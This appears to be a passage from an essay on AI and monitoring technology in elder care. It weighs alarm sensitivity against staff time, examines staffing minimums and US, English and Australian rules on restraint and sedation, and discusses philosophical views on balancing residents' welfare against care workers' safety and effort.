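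Reviews of the wider research reach similar conclusions, with exceptions. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* found that people mostly thought alarms added to the workload because hospitals and homes overused them. Staff responded calmly in care homes where managers accepted some risk and staff could adjust the alarm to the resident, but their response was disorganised where managers feared any fall and every alarm sounded for everyone. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* tallied the obstacles reported in earlier studies. The most common was that alarms don't work as the only measure against falls. Alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to constant alerts, was also common.

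### What an alarm threshold costs

Setting a bed alarm involves the same trade-off as setting the temperature threshold on Trilogy's chest monitor. Some hospital bed sensors wait about two seconds after the pressure changes before sounding an alarm. According to *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System*, this delay reduces false alarms but can make help arrive later. The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off in a care home where residents make four risky attempts to leave bed each night.

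| Each night | Sensitive setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Risky exits caught | 3.8 (95%) | 3.2 (80%) |
| Risky exits missed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Staff time on false alarms, at 4 minutes each | 160 minutes | 40 minutes |

The looser setting saves 120 minutes of staff time a night but misses 0.6 more risky exits, which works out to 200 minutes saved per extra miss. A manager who chooses it is treating a missed exit as less serious than 200 minutes of extra work, while one who chooses the sensitive setting is treating it as at least that serious. Either manager may not have thought of the threshold as a trade-off between staff time and missed exits, and if they left the factory setting alone, the vendor made that trade-off for them. In a written objective, the trade-off would be visible as a weight.

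Whether the 200 minutes are well spent depends on how often an alarm would have prevented a fall after a missed exit. If it would have done so in one of every two missed exits, the sensitive setting takes nearly seven hours of staff time to prevent one fall. Many people would accept that to save someone from a broken hip. If the figure is one in 20, preventing a fall takes about 67 hours, and staff could probably do more for residents by spending those hours on something else.

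Nobody knows with confidence how many falls bed alarms prevent. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, a plan for a hospital trial of using fewer bed alarms, cites a review that combined two earlier trials. Patients with alarms had 0.93 times the risk of falling, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might more than halve the risk or more than double it. Care homes differ from hospitals, but a vendor who counts every bed exit an alarm catches as a prevented fall is guessing.

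The sensitive setting could also result in staff reaching fewer risky exits, the opposite of its purpose. Only about one in 12 of its alarms would be real, compared with one in four on the looser setting. If staff on the sensitive setting ignored more than about one alarm in six at random, they would reach fewer risky exits than staff who answered every alarm on the looser one. Staff who know their residents, like those in the English homes, would choose better than at random which alarms to skip, but an agency worker on her first night would not.

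Better equipment can ease the trade-off. The hospital system described in *Enhancing Patient Safety* sends separate signals when a patient sits up, moves to the edge of the bed and leaves it, and staff choose for each patient whether to receive the first two. A care home could use these early warnings for a man who falls every week and turn them off for his steadier neighbour.

But who gains from the two saved hours depends on how they are used, not just on the threshold. If night staff spend them turning residents and taking them to the toilet, the looser setting may be better for residents as a group. If the provider instead cuts part of a night post, residents bear the extra misses without any benefit.

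### Too few staff

The rota also determines which setting seems possible. On the sensitive setting, false alarms take up 80 minutes of each worker's time if two are on duty, and 160 minutes if only one is. A manager with one worker may honestly say that the looser setting is necessary, even if the reason is a staffing decision or a failure to find anyone to hire.

The US came close to limiting how far providers could create necessities of this kind. In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates most nursing homes, set a minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. At least 0.55 of those hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse had to be on site at all times. A home with 100 residents would need about 44 eight-hour shifts a day to meet the 3.48-hour minimum.

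CMS never enforced these minimums. Federal district courts in Texas and Iowa struck them down in 2025, and a law signed on July 4 of that year barred the agency from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) then removed them from the regulations, effective February 2, 2026. It restored the earlier requirement for a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing, both of which the government can waive. Homes must still have enough staff to meet residents' needs, but federal rules don't define "enough" with a number. According to AONL's *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements for nursing homes*, they must also still carry out a facility assessment, which reviews what their residents need and what resources that takes.

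CMS argued that rural and tribal homes could not find the nurses they would need and that some would close, leaving residents with no care nearby. It also objected that a single national minimum does not account for how ill a home's residents are. These are serious objections, and a minimum does not help residents if it closes the only home in their county. But CMS also acknowledged that state minimums vary and do not guarantee a consistent national standard.

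In 2025 Finland lowered its legal minimum for round-the-clock care to 0.6 carers per client, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Services for older people*. *Vanhuspalvelujen tila 2025* (2026), from the national health institute THL, reports that units reduced their staffing ratios after the change and that staff numbers in this type of care fell by 7% in a year. Almost all units (98%) met the new minimum. Even so, a deputy ombudsman's inspectors found several situations in 2025 in which residents' care was clearly compromised, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Serious shortcomings in elderly care homes* (2026). These findings do not directly concern technology, but they show that providers may well run a smaller rota when they are allowed to.

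According to Väisänen and colleagues, Finnish law also lets a unit lower its staffing ratio by up to 0.04, though not below 0.60, if it has equipment that could replace care work. In a unit of 24 residents, a reduction of 0.04 is almost one post.

### Can AI hide a shortage?

Suppose a unit needs three people at night and has two. Without an AI monitor, the shortage is easy to see. Call bells ring unanswered, aides complain, and a daughter arrives at breakfast to find her father wet. The provider then installs a system that sends the two aides to the most urgent rooms and holds back the other alerts. Residents in the less urgent rooms still wait, but no one has a record of it. Complaints fall, and when the manager plans next year's budget, the third post looks unnecessary. The provider can also cite a year of quiet nights in its next facility assessment.

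An AI that makes up for a staff shortage may also hide it. The Finnish time study is consistent with this worry, since units with monitoring had fewer night staff, but units that were already short of staff may have bought monitoring to cope. Most of the Swedish officials in *Decision makers’ perceptions on implementing welfare technology in Swedish municipal elder care* said the aim was to relieve staff and described cost savings as a welcome side effect. They may well mean it, but their good intentions offer limited protection because whoever sets the budget five years later may have different aims.

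Residents, however, need help tonight, whatever caused the shortage. A man who has slid to the floor at two in the morning is better off if someone knows. Denying him a sensor so that his fall will embarrass the provider would use him to make a point. In some places, an embarrassed provider still couldn't find more staff. Eggleston and colleagues cite a projection that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

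That is a good reason to install the sensor, but it does not justify removing the third post. A provider can use the system and still record how the shortage affects residents, including how many alerts the software held back and how long people waited. If an advisory AI recommends the usual shower because only one aide is on duty, it can also show that a towel bath with two aides would have been better. Otherwise, the aide and the resident's family may mistake the shower for the best care available.

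Some of the work also needs more than one person, however well the software directs it. Väisänen and colleagues warn that a unit needs a certain number of staff regardless of its technology, so that enough people are there to help when someone falls.

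## Where does the law draw the line between protecting staff and convenience?

An American nursing home may not restrain a resident because it is short of staff. Homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the government's health insurance programmes, may not use physical restraints or drugs to restrain anyone "for purposes of discipline or convenience" when the person's medical symptoms do not require it. Inspectors use a manual to apply this rule, and the guidance in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) took effect in April 2025. Section F604 covers physical restraints and F605 covers drugs. CMS's *Revision History for LTC Survey Process Documents and Files* (2026) lists a later update to the manual, in July 2025, but does not describe what changed.

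Under F605, convenience means giving a resident an unnecessary drug that, "intentionally or unintentionally", changes their behaviour so that they are subdued or need less effort from staff. Older CMS guidance defined it as action a home takes to control a resident's behaviour, or to manage it with less effort, when this is not in the resident's best interest. The older wording suggested that inspectors should ask what staff were trying to do, but under the new wording they should focus on what happened to the resident.

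A drug that saves staff effort is a restraint only if it is also unnecessary. A painkiller that stops a resident from lashing out makes her easier to wash, but that is no reason to object to it. CMS counts even a drug approved for the resident's symptoms as unnecessary if staff should have tried a safer approach first. A drug can also become a restraint if a home keeps giving it after the original symptom has gone and it sedates the resident or makes her easier to care for.

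The regulation still contains the phrase "for purposes of", which suggests a motive, and the manual can't amend it. A home that sedated someone through an honest mistake might argue that CMS has read the rule too broadly. But the home would still be subject to a separate ban on unnecessary drugs, which inspectors also enforce under F605 and which applies regardless of purpose.

### Sedation before a bath

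An example in F605 closely resembles the case of the woman who hits the aide who showers her. A resident resists a bath and pinches staff, who become upset. They don't assess what the resident needs or try to deal with the resistance without drugs. Before the next bath, staff medicate the resident to subdue them. CMS lists this as an example of discipline, which it defines as action taken to punish or penalise a resident.

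Suppose nobody is upset, but an advisory AI predicts trouble at the next bath and suggests asking the doctor for a sedative. The aide passes this on in good faith, and the doctor agrees. This would be hard to call discipline, because nobody is punishing anyone. It would still be convenience if staff had skipped the same steps and the drug made the resident easier to bathe.

Those steps include looking for a cause. CMS tells homes to consider pain, infection, noise, hunger, an unfamiliar care worker, a poor response by staff, and fear of something the resident has misunderstood. If the resident pinches because lifting her arm hurts, a sedative may stop the pinching without treating the pain.

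Staff safety can still justify a drug, since CMS accepts that a psychotropic drug (one that affects mental processes and behaviour) may be appropriate when behaviour endangers "the resident or others". Staff must normally have tried several other approaches without success, or a doctor must have explained why they would be medically wrong for the resident.

The guidance on drugs does not specify that "others" includes staff, but an example elsewhere in the manual implies it. A home discharged a resident as a danger to others after the resident tried to hit a staff member during morning care over several days. Inspectors found that staff had not been giving the resident's prescribed pain medication before morning care, as the care plan required, and that the resident had never tried to hit anyone when the pain was under control. CMS rejects the claim of danger because the home had caused the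 problem by leaving the pain untreated, and does not object that the person at risk was a staff member.

CMS sets no threshold for how much danger separates protecting staff from convenience. A man who has broken a worker's jaw is plainly dangerous, but a woman who pinches may only be unpleasant to wash.

An order to give an antipsychotic "as needed" expires after 14 days, and the prescriber must examine the resident in person before writing a new one. A report from staff does not count as an examination, so an AI's summary of their notes presumably would not either. Homes must also try to reduce the dose of any psychotropic drug unless there is a medical reason not to. For a new prescription, CMS gives the example of trying in two separate quarters of the first year.

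Other safeguards depend on paperwork. If a home's records show that staff tried other approaches without success, CMS treats this as evidence that the drug was necessary. Homes already use AI to draft care plans, and if a system can write a convincing account of failed attempts, such records become less reliable evidence that staff tried anything else.

### Why a test of effect suits a machine

A care AI has no motive for an inspector to discover. Its developers may have wanted calmer baths and the provider may have wanted fewer injuries, while the aide followed the top suggestion on her screen. If the law found convenience only where someone intended to save effort at the resident's expense, all of them could truthfully deny that intention.

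An inspector applying F605 can check whether the resident now sleeps during hours when she used to be awake, whether she takes less effort to look after, and whether anyone tried something safer. CMS also holds homes responsible for knowing how the drugs they give affect residents, so a home could hardly excuse giving a sedative by saying that software recommended it.

Under F605, inspectors cite the home rather than the aide. The home chose the system, decided how many people would be on duty and could have noticed that the resident was drowsy. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to blame people who meant well.

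A more serious limitation is that the legal definitions of convenience apply only to restraint. They don't cover an AI scheduler that always ranks a rushed shower above a towel bath, or a monitor that holds back alerts from the less urgent rooms, though both may save staff effort by giving residents less than their welfare calls for. Inspectors might criticise the home under other rules, such as those on neglect or sufficient staffing, but a developer who checked the system only against F604 and F605 would miss most of the ways it could serve staff convenience.

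### Holding, strapping and alarms

F604 applies a similar test of effect to physical restraints. It also lists staff explanations that may indicate convenience: they were too busy to watch the resident, they had told managers the shift was understaffed and nothing changed, or temporary workers did not know how to approach the resident. These explanations count against the home even if they are true and the workers have good reason to complain.

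In one of CMS's examples, a man kept falling when he tried to get from his wheelchair to his bed after meals. He had repeatedly asked staff to help him lie down. They strapped him into the chair with a belt while they looked after other residents in the dining room. He tried to stand with the belt on, the chair tipped over, and he went to hospital with a broken hand and bleeding inside his skull.

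Another CMS example of restraint for convenience or discipline is staff holding down a confused resident's arms and legs to finish care while the resident fights them. CMS makes an exception for a brief hold in an emergency to give necessary medical care that a doctor or other practitioner has ordered.

Staff can also restrain a resident who is an imminent danger, such as one who is physically attacking other people, but only as a last resort. They have to watch the resident throughout, obtain an order during the restraint or immediately afterwards, look for a cause such as infection or pain, and let go as soon as the danger ends. An aide may therefore hold a man to stop him from punching her colleague, but she can't keep holding him afterwards to get his shirt on.

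Some monitoring equipment falls under F604 too. A bed or chair alarm can act as a restraint if a resident becomes afraid to move in case it goes off. CMS is concerned with alarms that residents can hear, so a sensor that silently alerts an aide's phone would avoid this problem. A virtual sitter whose voice comes from a device when a resident sits up might still cause it, although the guidance does not discuss that case.

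### Where the American rule falls short

*Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*, by the inspector general of the US health department, reviews 40 nursing home inspections and reports that homes gave antipsychotics to residents with dementia to manage their behaviour for the benefit of staff. According to LeadingAge, the inspections took place between 2018 and 2021 and focused on dementia and schizophrenia. They show that homes broke the rule before the new guidance came in, but not how often a typical home did so.

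KFF Health News' *They Resisted Giving Their Mom Sedating Drugs* reports that antipsychotic use fell from 24% of nursing home residents in 2011 to 14% in 2025, excluding residents diagnosed with schizophrenia. Some of this drop may not be real. According to LeadingAge, the inspector general also found that homes were assigning schizophrenia diagnoses to get around the measure. A resident with a false diagnosis would be left out of the figures while still taking the drug.

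The federal rule does not cover assisted living, which the states regulate. KFF Health News describes the case of Marjorie Tingley, 85, who lived in a Michigan memory care unit. In late 2024, the unit said she had started hitting or kicking aides who tried to change and bathe her. It insisted on sedating medication, which her sons refused because of the official warnings about the drugs. Over five weeks, the unit sent her to hospital emergency rooms eight times, and after the last trip it would not take her back. She died shortly after moving to another facility.

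The family alleged that the hospital trips were retaliation for refusing the drugs. The owner denies all the allegations and said it had acted to protect residents and workers. A judge dismissed the family's negligence claim, and their claims of wrongful eviction and emotional distress are due to go to trial in 2027. The aides may have been in danger, and the sons may have been right that a sedative was the wrong response. If a provider bought the same advisory AI for a nursing home and for a unit like this one, only the nursing home would have to comply with F605.

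### Two sisters and a hoist

Restraint rules limit what staff may do to a resident, but an English court has also considered how much physical risk staff can be required to take when caring for a disabled person. The case concerned two sisters, A and B, aged 26 and 22, who had profound physical and learning disabilities and lived with their mother and stepfather. Care workers had to move them for almost everything, including getting out of bed and into the bath. East Sussex County Council, which employed the workers, wanted them to use equipment such as hoists, while the parents wanted some lifts done by hand.

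In *A & Ors v East Sussex County Council*, the judge, Munby (2003), explained that the regulations on lifting apply only where there is a real risk of injury to the worker. Where there is, the employer must avoid the lift so far as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The law does not require employers to remove all risk. An employer decides what is reasonably practicable by weighing the benefit of avoiding the risk against the burden of doing so, and Munby held that the employer must include the disabled person's needs and rights in this assessment.

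The employer has to estimate how likely the workers are to be injured and how badly, given the particular people who will do the lifting. It must look at the pattern of lifting over a period, typically a day, because a worker might reasonably do a certain lift by hand once a day but not many times. A care AI that scored each lift separately could approve ten lifts in a shift that are each acceptable but together strain an aide's back.

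The employer has to consider the physical, emotional and social effects of each method on the disabled person, including any fear or refusal. The sisters could not explain what they wanted. Munby was inclined to agree with their lawyer that someone should write a rough "dictionary" of their sounds and gestures, based on what their parents had learned over the years. Care workers would give great weight to the parents' interpretation but make the final decision themselves.

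The employer then balances the effects on the disabled person and the care worker, and neither person's rights "trump" the other's. Munby acknowledged that calling this a balance can be unhelpful, since there is no common scale for comparing a strained back with a missed swim.

The sisters' lawyer wanted a stronger rule. She argued that if A or B showed measurable distress at the hoist, workers should lift her by hand unless they faced a very high risk of very serious injury. Her reason was that society expects care workers, a little like firefighters, to take unusual risks because their work is so valuable. The independent adviser on lifting would have allowed manual lifting only when a hoist was physically impossible to use or in exceptional circumstances such as a fire.

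Munby rejected both positions. He agreed that the sisters' rights weighed heavily, because disability had already deprived them of so much that other people enjoy. But he refused to assume that people accept a danger by taking a job that involves it, and pointed out that the same reasoning would justify sending boys up chimneys. He also questioned whether being lifted by hand is always more dignified than being lifted by a machine, since someone might prefer a hoist to being picked up by a stranger.

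He expected workers to use hoists for most of the routine lifts in the house, but a blanket ban on manual lifting would almost certainly be unlawful. It would probably also be unlawful to leave either sister on the lavatory for a long time, in a chair where she might develop bedsores, or in her own waste for any appreciable time. The sisters should be able to go swimming once or twice a week, even though the pool had no hoist and workers would have to lift them by hand.

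By this reasoning, the woman's screaming and pushing the sling away does not automatically rule out the hoist. But if her resistance is prolonged or her distress is obviously great, staff may exceptionally need to lift her by hand. Leaving her in bed day after day to avoid both problems would be the hardest choice to defend. Munby's approach gives no weight to the effort this would save staff each morning.

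A care home can't simply adopt these conclusions, though. Munby limited his principles to disabled people receiving care in their own homes, where the home can be adapted and a few workers can get to know one person and be trained in their care. He warned that other settings might call for a somewhat different approach. In a care home, agency workers may never have met the resident, and a slow lift for one person can keep another waiting. But a care home can also keep several kinds of hoist and has colleagues nearby. Even for the sisters, Munby left decisions about individual lifts to the council, which had not finished its assessments.

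### Whose harm can justify restraint?

Section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, is narrower than the American guidance. The Act protects care workers from liability when they act in the best interests of someone who cannot consent. If they restrain that person, they keep this protection only if they reasonably believe the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person being restrained, rather than to staff. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is.

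English care workers can still defend themselves and others. The Act's code of practice cites a power under the common law (law made by judges) to take necessary action against someone who may harm other people. Separate 2014 regulations for care providers in England also allow proportionate restraint to prevent harm to the person "or another individual".

Under Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 and its rules, in force since November 2025, a provider may use a restrictive practice only as a last resort to prevent harm to the resident or other people. The provider must first consider the likely effect on the resident and must use the least restrictive form for the shortest time. The provider must also get consent from the resident or someone entitled to decide for them, although the rules relax some conditions in an emergency.

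| Law | Whose harm can justify restraint | What makes something a restraint |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing home guidance (F604 and F605) | The resident or others | Mainly the effect on the resident, together with a lack of medical need in the case of drugs |
| Mental Capacity Act, section 6 | The restrained person | Force or the threat of it against resistance, or any restriction of movement |
| England's 2014 care regulations | The resident or another individual | Acts intended to control or restrain |
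| Australia's aged care rules | The resident or other persons | The effect on rights or movement, but for drugs the main purpose of giving them |

The last column matters more for care AI than the differences over whose harm counts. In Australia, a drug is a chemical restraint if its primary purpose is to influence behaviour, with exceptions such as treatment for a diagnosed illness. Someone checking compliance must therefore establish why the prescriber chose the drug. A doctor who acts on an AI's prediction of "agitation" has a purpose, but she may have adopted it from the prediction without knowing that developers had trained the system on how much trouble residents caused.

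Excluding harm to others from the stated grounds for restraint doesn't necessarily protect residents better. A provider in England could argue that restraining a man who punches people is good for him, because someone may hit him back or he may lose his place in the home. That will sometimes be true, but the provider could use the same argument to present almost any benefit to staff as a benefit to the resident. If the provider has to record that it restrained him to protect an aide, his family can at least ask how badly he might have hurt her and what else staff had tried.

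### What employers owe their workers

An aide who isn't allowed to sedate a resident for her own convenience still has a claim to a safe workplace. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. As Munby sets out, the Act also requires them to protect other people their work may put at risk. A care home therefore has a duty to both the aide operating a hoist and the resident being lifted.

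The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for violence in health care. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, began work on one in 2016, but the effort has stalled. The agency relies instead on every employer's general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty applies more clearly to a resident known to break staff members' bones than to one who bruises them every week.

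New York has gone further than the federal government. A 2025 state law requires both nursing homes and hospitals to have programmes for preventing violence against their workers. A nursing home could not use such a programme to justify sedating residents, because the federal restraint rule would still apply. It could instead add a second aide to difficult baths, train staff or treat pain earlier, all at its own expense.

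American regulation is uneven as a result. An inspector who suspects that a home has sedated a resident for convenience can consult pages of definitions and examples, graded by severity, but a federal safety inspector looking into assaults on the home's aides can apply only the general duty. A provider that chose its AI's objective mainly to satisfy regulators would have more reason to track drowsy residents than injured aides.

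### A case the laws would treat differently

Suppose a woman with dementia is soaked in urine and fights the two aides trying to change her. Under F604, holding down her arms and legs to finish would suggest restraint for convenience. Under section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act, the same hold could be lawful if the aides reasonably believed it was necessary to stop her skin from breaking down and used no more force than the risk justified.

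Neither American nor English law lets the aides leave the resident wet. American residents have a right to be free from neglect, and Munby thought it would probably be unlawful to leave the sisters in the same condition. In both countries the aides should first try something gentler, such as coming back in ten minutes, sending someone she likes or changing her pad while she stands. The laws differ only if all of that fails. English law then gives the aides a test to apply, while the American guidance has exceptions for emergency medical care and imminent danger, which may not cover a wet pad.

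The laws agree on much of what comes before that point. They require staff to consider the individual and look for a less restrictive option, and a busy shift is not sufficient reason to restrain someone under any of them. In Munby's approach, workload can count when repeated lifting adds up to a real risk of injury, but saving effort does not. Protecting another person from harm can be a good reason to act in all three countries, although in England this is covered by other parts of the law, not section 6.

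F605 and Munby's balance differ on whether intention matters and on how to decide between the resident and the worker. F605 sets conditions that a home must meet before it gives a drug, so an aide's injuries cannot make up for a failure to look for the cause of a resident's distress. Munby's balance has fewer fixed steps and leaves more to the employer's judgment. A developer could turn parts of either into software, but neither specifies how many minor injuries to staff would justify making one resident drowsy for an afternoon.

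## Why should a worker's injury count for more than saved effort?

The number of minor staff injuries that would justify making one resident drowsy for an afternoon depends partly on whose interests a care AI should weigh at all. One view is that it should serve only the resident and leave staff safety to the employer. Another is that it should weigh everyone's welfare equally, so a given harm counts the same whoever suffers it. A middle view is that staff have claims on the system, meaning things they can ask for because of what they stand to gain or lose, but only when those claims are serious enough compared with what the resident would lose.

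### Serving the resident alone

Few people would want a doctor to choose between two treatments based on which is less trouble for the nurses, and families expect advice about a resident's care to meet the same standard. Employers can also protect staff without making residents worse off, such as by buying hoists or hiring a second aide. An advisory AI can't do either, so if it gives weight to staff interests, its advice may leave a resident worse off in order to protect staff when the provider should have bought that protection.

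Any weight given to staff safety also warrants some distrust, because it could easily grow to cover staff convenience. Staff enter the data and providers buy the product, while many residents can't complain.

A worker has to carry out whatever the system suggests. If the system was designed to consider only residents' interests, it could advise an aide alone on the night shift to lift a resident by hand, as long as the lift was safe for the resident. The employer owes the aide protection, but the advice on her phone is part of how the employer runs the shift, so leaving her safety to the employer works only if the employer's tools take it into account.

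Seaward, Morgan and Thomson (2023), in *Key issues of health and safety for workers in residential aged care*, interviewed nine experts on Australian care homes, including regulators, researchers and people who represent employers and workers. Several described homes that put residents' safety ahead of workers' safety. One recalled a survey in which workers wrote that they almost felt they shouldn't report being hit by someone with dementia who couldn't control their arms. The experts came from one researcher's professional network, so the study can't show how common this is, but it suggests that putting residents first can discourage workers from reporting injuries. *Care workers, the unacknowledged persons in person-centred care*, which draws on interviews from the MARQUE programme, found that some staff felt nobody treated them as persons.

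An aide's injury should count because it harms her. A defender of the resident-only view could still include most injuries in the objective, since residents need healthy staff and an aide with a bad back can't turn anyone over. But on that reasoning, her injury would hardly count if the provider could replace her quickly.

### Weighing everyone equally

A broken wrist hurts an aide about as much as it would hurt anyone else her age. On the equal-weight view, everyone's welfare therefore counts the same, whatever their job. This gives developers a clear procedure: estimate what each person gains or loses, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

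When small savings of effort are added together, they can outweigh a serious harm to one resident. Suppose a drug would do a resident harm worth 60 on some scale and save each of 100 workers effort worth 1. The savings total 100, so a plain sum favours the drug. One home would rarely have 100 workers with an interest in one resident, but such sums become realistic when a software vendor chooses one default setting for several hundred homes. Tens of thousands of workers might each save a minute while a handful of residents suffer badly.

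Even if saved effort is given a lower weight, enough workers can still outweigh the resident. It takes more than 60 workers at full weight and more than 600 at a tenth of that weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone must choose between giving an innocent person electric shocks and spoiling a televised match for millions of viewers. Many people would spoil the match, no matter how many viewers there were.

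### Wages, exits and blame

One objection to the equal-weight view is that workers, unlike residents, are paid to be there. This is a good argument about effort, because a wage buys someone's time and effort for a shift. An aide who spends ten minutes on a bath instead of seven is still doing what she agreed to do. It is a poor argument about injury, because her wage for washing people doesn't compensate her for a damaged wrist. Even for effort, the wage covers only a reasonable day's work, so an aide who regularly does two people's jobs is giving more than she agreed to.

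Workers may find it hard to leave, even though they are formally free to. One expert in the Australian study described people who work 60 to 70 hours a week across two or three homes to make ends meet, and migrant workers who fear authority and don't know their rights. If an aide does resign, her replacement faces the same risk of injury at the bath.

Scanlon's account of choice explains why a way out is not always enough. He imagines a city that has to move hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. If officials have done enough to warn and protect people, a woman who climbs the barrier to have a look can't hold them responsible for her damaged lungs. What matters, on this account, is whether she had a worthwhile opportunity to avoid the harm. A home that tells an aide "he hits" and then sends her in alone has given her very little opportunity to avoid it. (Munby rejected a similar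 argument in the East Sussex case.)

Some workers don't feel free to leave the room when a resident is violent. In *Routinized violence*, a study of care workers' views on involuntary treatment, an aide describes being told to walk away from violent residents but finding it hard because the residents needed help.

Residents usually can't leave, and many can't explain what they want. That is a strong reason to work harder at finding out what they lose, but a weaker reason to give each known loss more weight. If nobody has recorded whether a resident was frightened, a developer shouldn't assume that the resident wasn't.

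Residents may deserve extra weight because many of them are already badly off. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that the reason to relieve someone's pain can depend on how badly off they would otherwise be. But this reasoning would apply equally to a low-paid aide with a ruined back.

An aide's injury counts no less when the resident who caused it is blameless. A resident with dementia who hits an aide often doesn't understand what is happening, so nobody should punish her, and her suffering counts in full. But the aide did nothing wrong either. If someone having a seizure breaks a bystander's nose, nobody thinks the injury matters less because it was unintentional. The resident's innocence may still limit the response, since many people think it is acceptable to do more harm to stop a deliberate attacker than to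 stop someone who is confused and frightened.

The label staff give a resident's behaviour also matters. Barth (2024), in *“Challenging behavior” in dementia care*, points out that the term covers aggression, restlessness and apathy, and that it describes a practical problem for care staff. A resident who sits all day with no interest in anything endangers no one. If developers count her as "challenging" along with a man who punches people, the total can't measure staff safety.

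### When small claims don't add up

The view that only serious staff claims should count draws on a position that philosophers call limited aggregation. It allows many people's claims to outweigh one person's, but only if each of the many claims is serious enough compared with that person's. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, uses it to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and why many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

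A later paper, Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), sets out the principle. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, and claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

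Suppose, for illustration, that a claim is relevant if it is at least a third as strong as the strongest claim against it. In each row below, a drug would cause one resident a harm of 60 and spare staff burdens totaling 100.

| Burden the drug would spare staff | Plain sum | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each of 100 workers | Staff, by 100 to 60 | Resident, because claims of 1 are irrelevant |
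| 25 for each of four workers | Staff, by 100 to 60 | Staff, because claims of 25 are relevant |
| 100 for one worker | Staff, by 100 to 60 | Staff, by 100 to 60 |

Nobody has shown that a third is the right fraction. Voorhoeve counts a weaker claim as relevant if the person who holds it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could put it ahead of the stronger one. Someone may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic even if a stranger dies as a result, but they may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Similarly, an aide could decently refuse a lift that is likely to seriously injure her back, even if the hoist frightens the resident, but she couldn't decently ask a doctor to drug the resident so that she can finish ten minutes early.

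Care homes differ from these cases in two ways. Voorhoeve's example involves strangers, whereas an aide has agreed to look after the resident and so has less freedom to put her own comfort first. The paper also considers only public action to relieve naturally occurring harms, but staff who sedate a resident cause the harm themselves. Many people think harming someone requires a better reason than failing to help them. The four workers in the table may therefore have relevant claims that together outweigh the resident's without justifying the drug.

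The 2015 paper reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents considered whether enough cases of paraplegia, or enough mild headaches, could outweigh a young adult's life. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as limited aggregation implies. Another 31% said no to both, and only 4% said yes to both, as a plain sum implies. Voorhoeve warns that these people probably aren't typical even of philosophers. But the public has objected to a plain sum in at least one real case. In 1990, there was an outcry when Oregon officials recommended, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, prioritizing capping teeth over treating fatal appendicitis.

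In an earlier paper, *Are there irrelevant utilities?*, Frances Kamm (1998) asks when we should ignore a smaller additional good when choosing between options. She seeks the answer by combining the objective view of people's interests with each person's own view.

Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about trivial benefits through contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Objections must come from individuals, so a hundred aides can't combine theirs. A resident could reasonably reject a principle that let staff sedate her to save effort, because no single aide would lose nearly as much under a principle that forbade it.

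Objections to a principle can include the general effects of living under it. Scanlon discusses a case of Parfit's in which a man could give up an organ and lose a few years of life so that someone else would gain many more. A rule that required this would leave nobody secure in their own body, since anyone who received an organ could lose it to the next person with a greater need. An aide could object similarly to a rule that required her to risk her back whenever a resident would gain slightly more than she lost. A resident could object that if staff may drug her when they are busy, she is less secure even on days when they don't.

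A strict refusal to pool objections goes too far. In another example based on Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people each suffer it for one day less. Comparing people one at a time favours sparing the one person. Limited aggregation avoids this result, because each of the million has a claim that is easily large enough to count.

### An option nobody takes

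Limited aggregation has an odd feature of its own. Suppose a scheduler has one spare worker for an hour. She could help with a lift likely to injure an aide (a claim of 60), change four residents lying in wet beds (25 each), or take 20 residents into the garden (10 each).

If the only options are the beds and the garden, the garden claims count because they are more than a third of 25, and the garden wins by 200 to 100. If the lift is added, the garden claims are too small to count beside its claim of 60, and the beds beat the lift by 100 to 60. Adding the lift moves the worker from the garden to the beds, although she doesn't help with the lift in either case.

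The philosophers Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and John Halstead have objected to results like this. It seems strange that respect for the aide's back would be a reason to change someone else's sheets.

Voorhoeve replies that promises can work in the same way. A man with a spare room is entitled to live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker. But if a friend asks to stay, and the man once promised to return the friend's hospitality, he can no longer keep the room empty just for his own comfort. He may still turn the friend down to take in the asylum seeker, so the friend's request changes what he may do even if he refuses it.

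The reply shows that the pattern isn't absurd. It could still cause trouble in software, because whoever draws up the list of options can change the result. If a provider left the dangerous lift off the list, the software would send the spare worker to the garden.

### A hundred workers, or one worker a hundred times

Limited aggregation stops different people's small claims from adding up, but it doesn't stop one person's from doing so. If 100 workers each spend an extra minute on a bath, none of them is noticeably worse off by the evening, but a worker who does all the extra work day after day may be.

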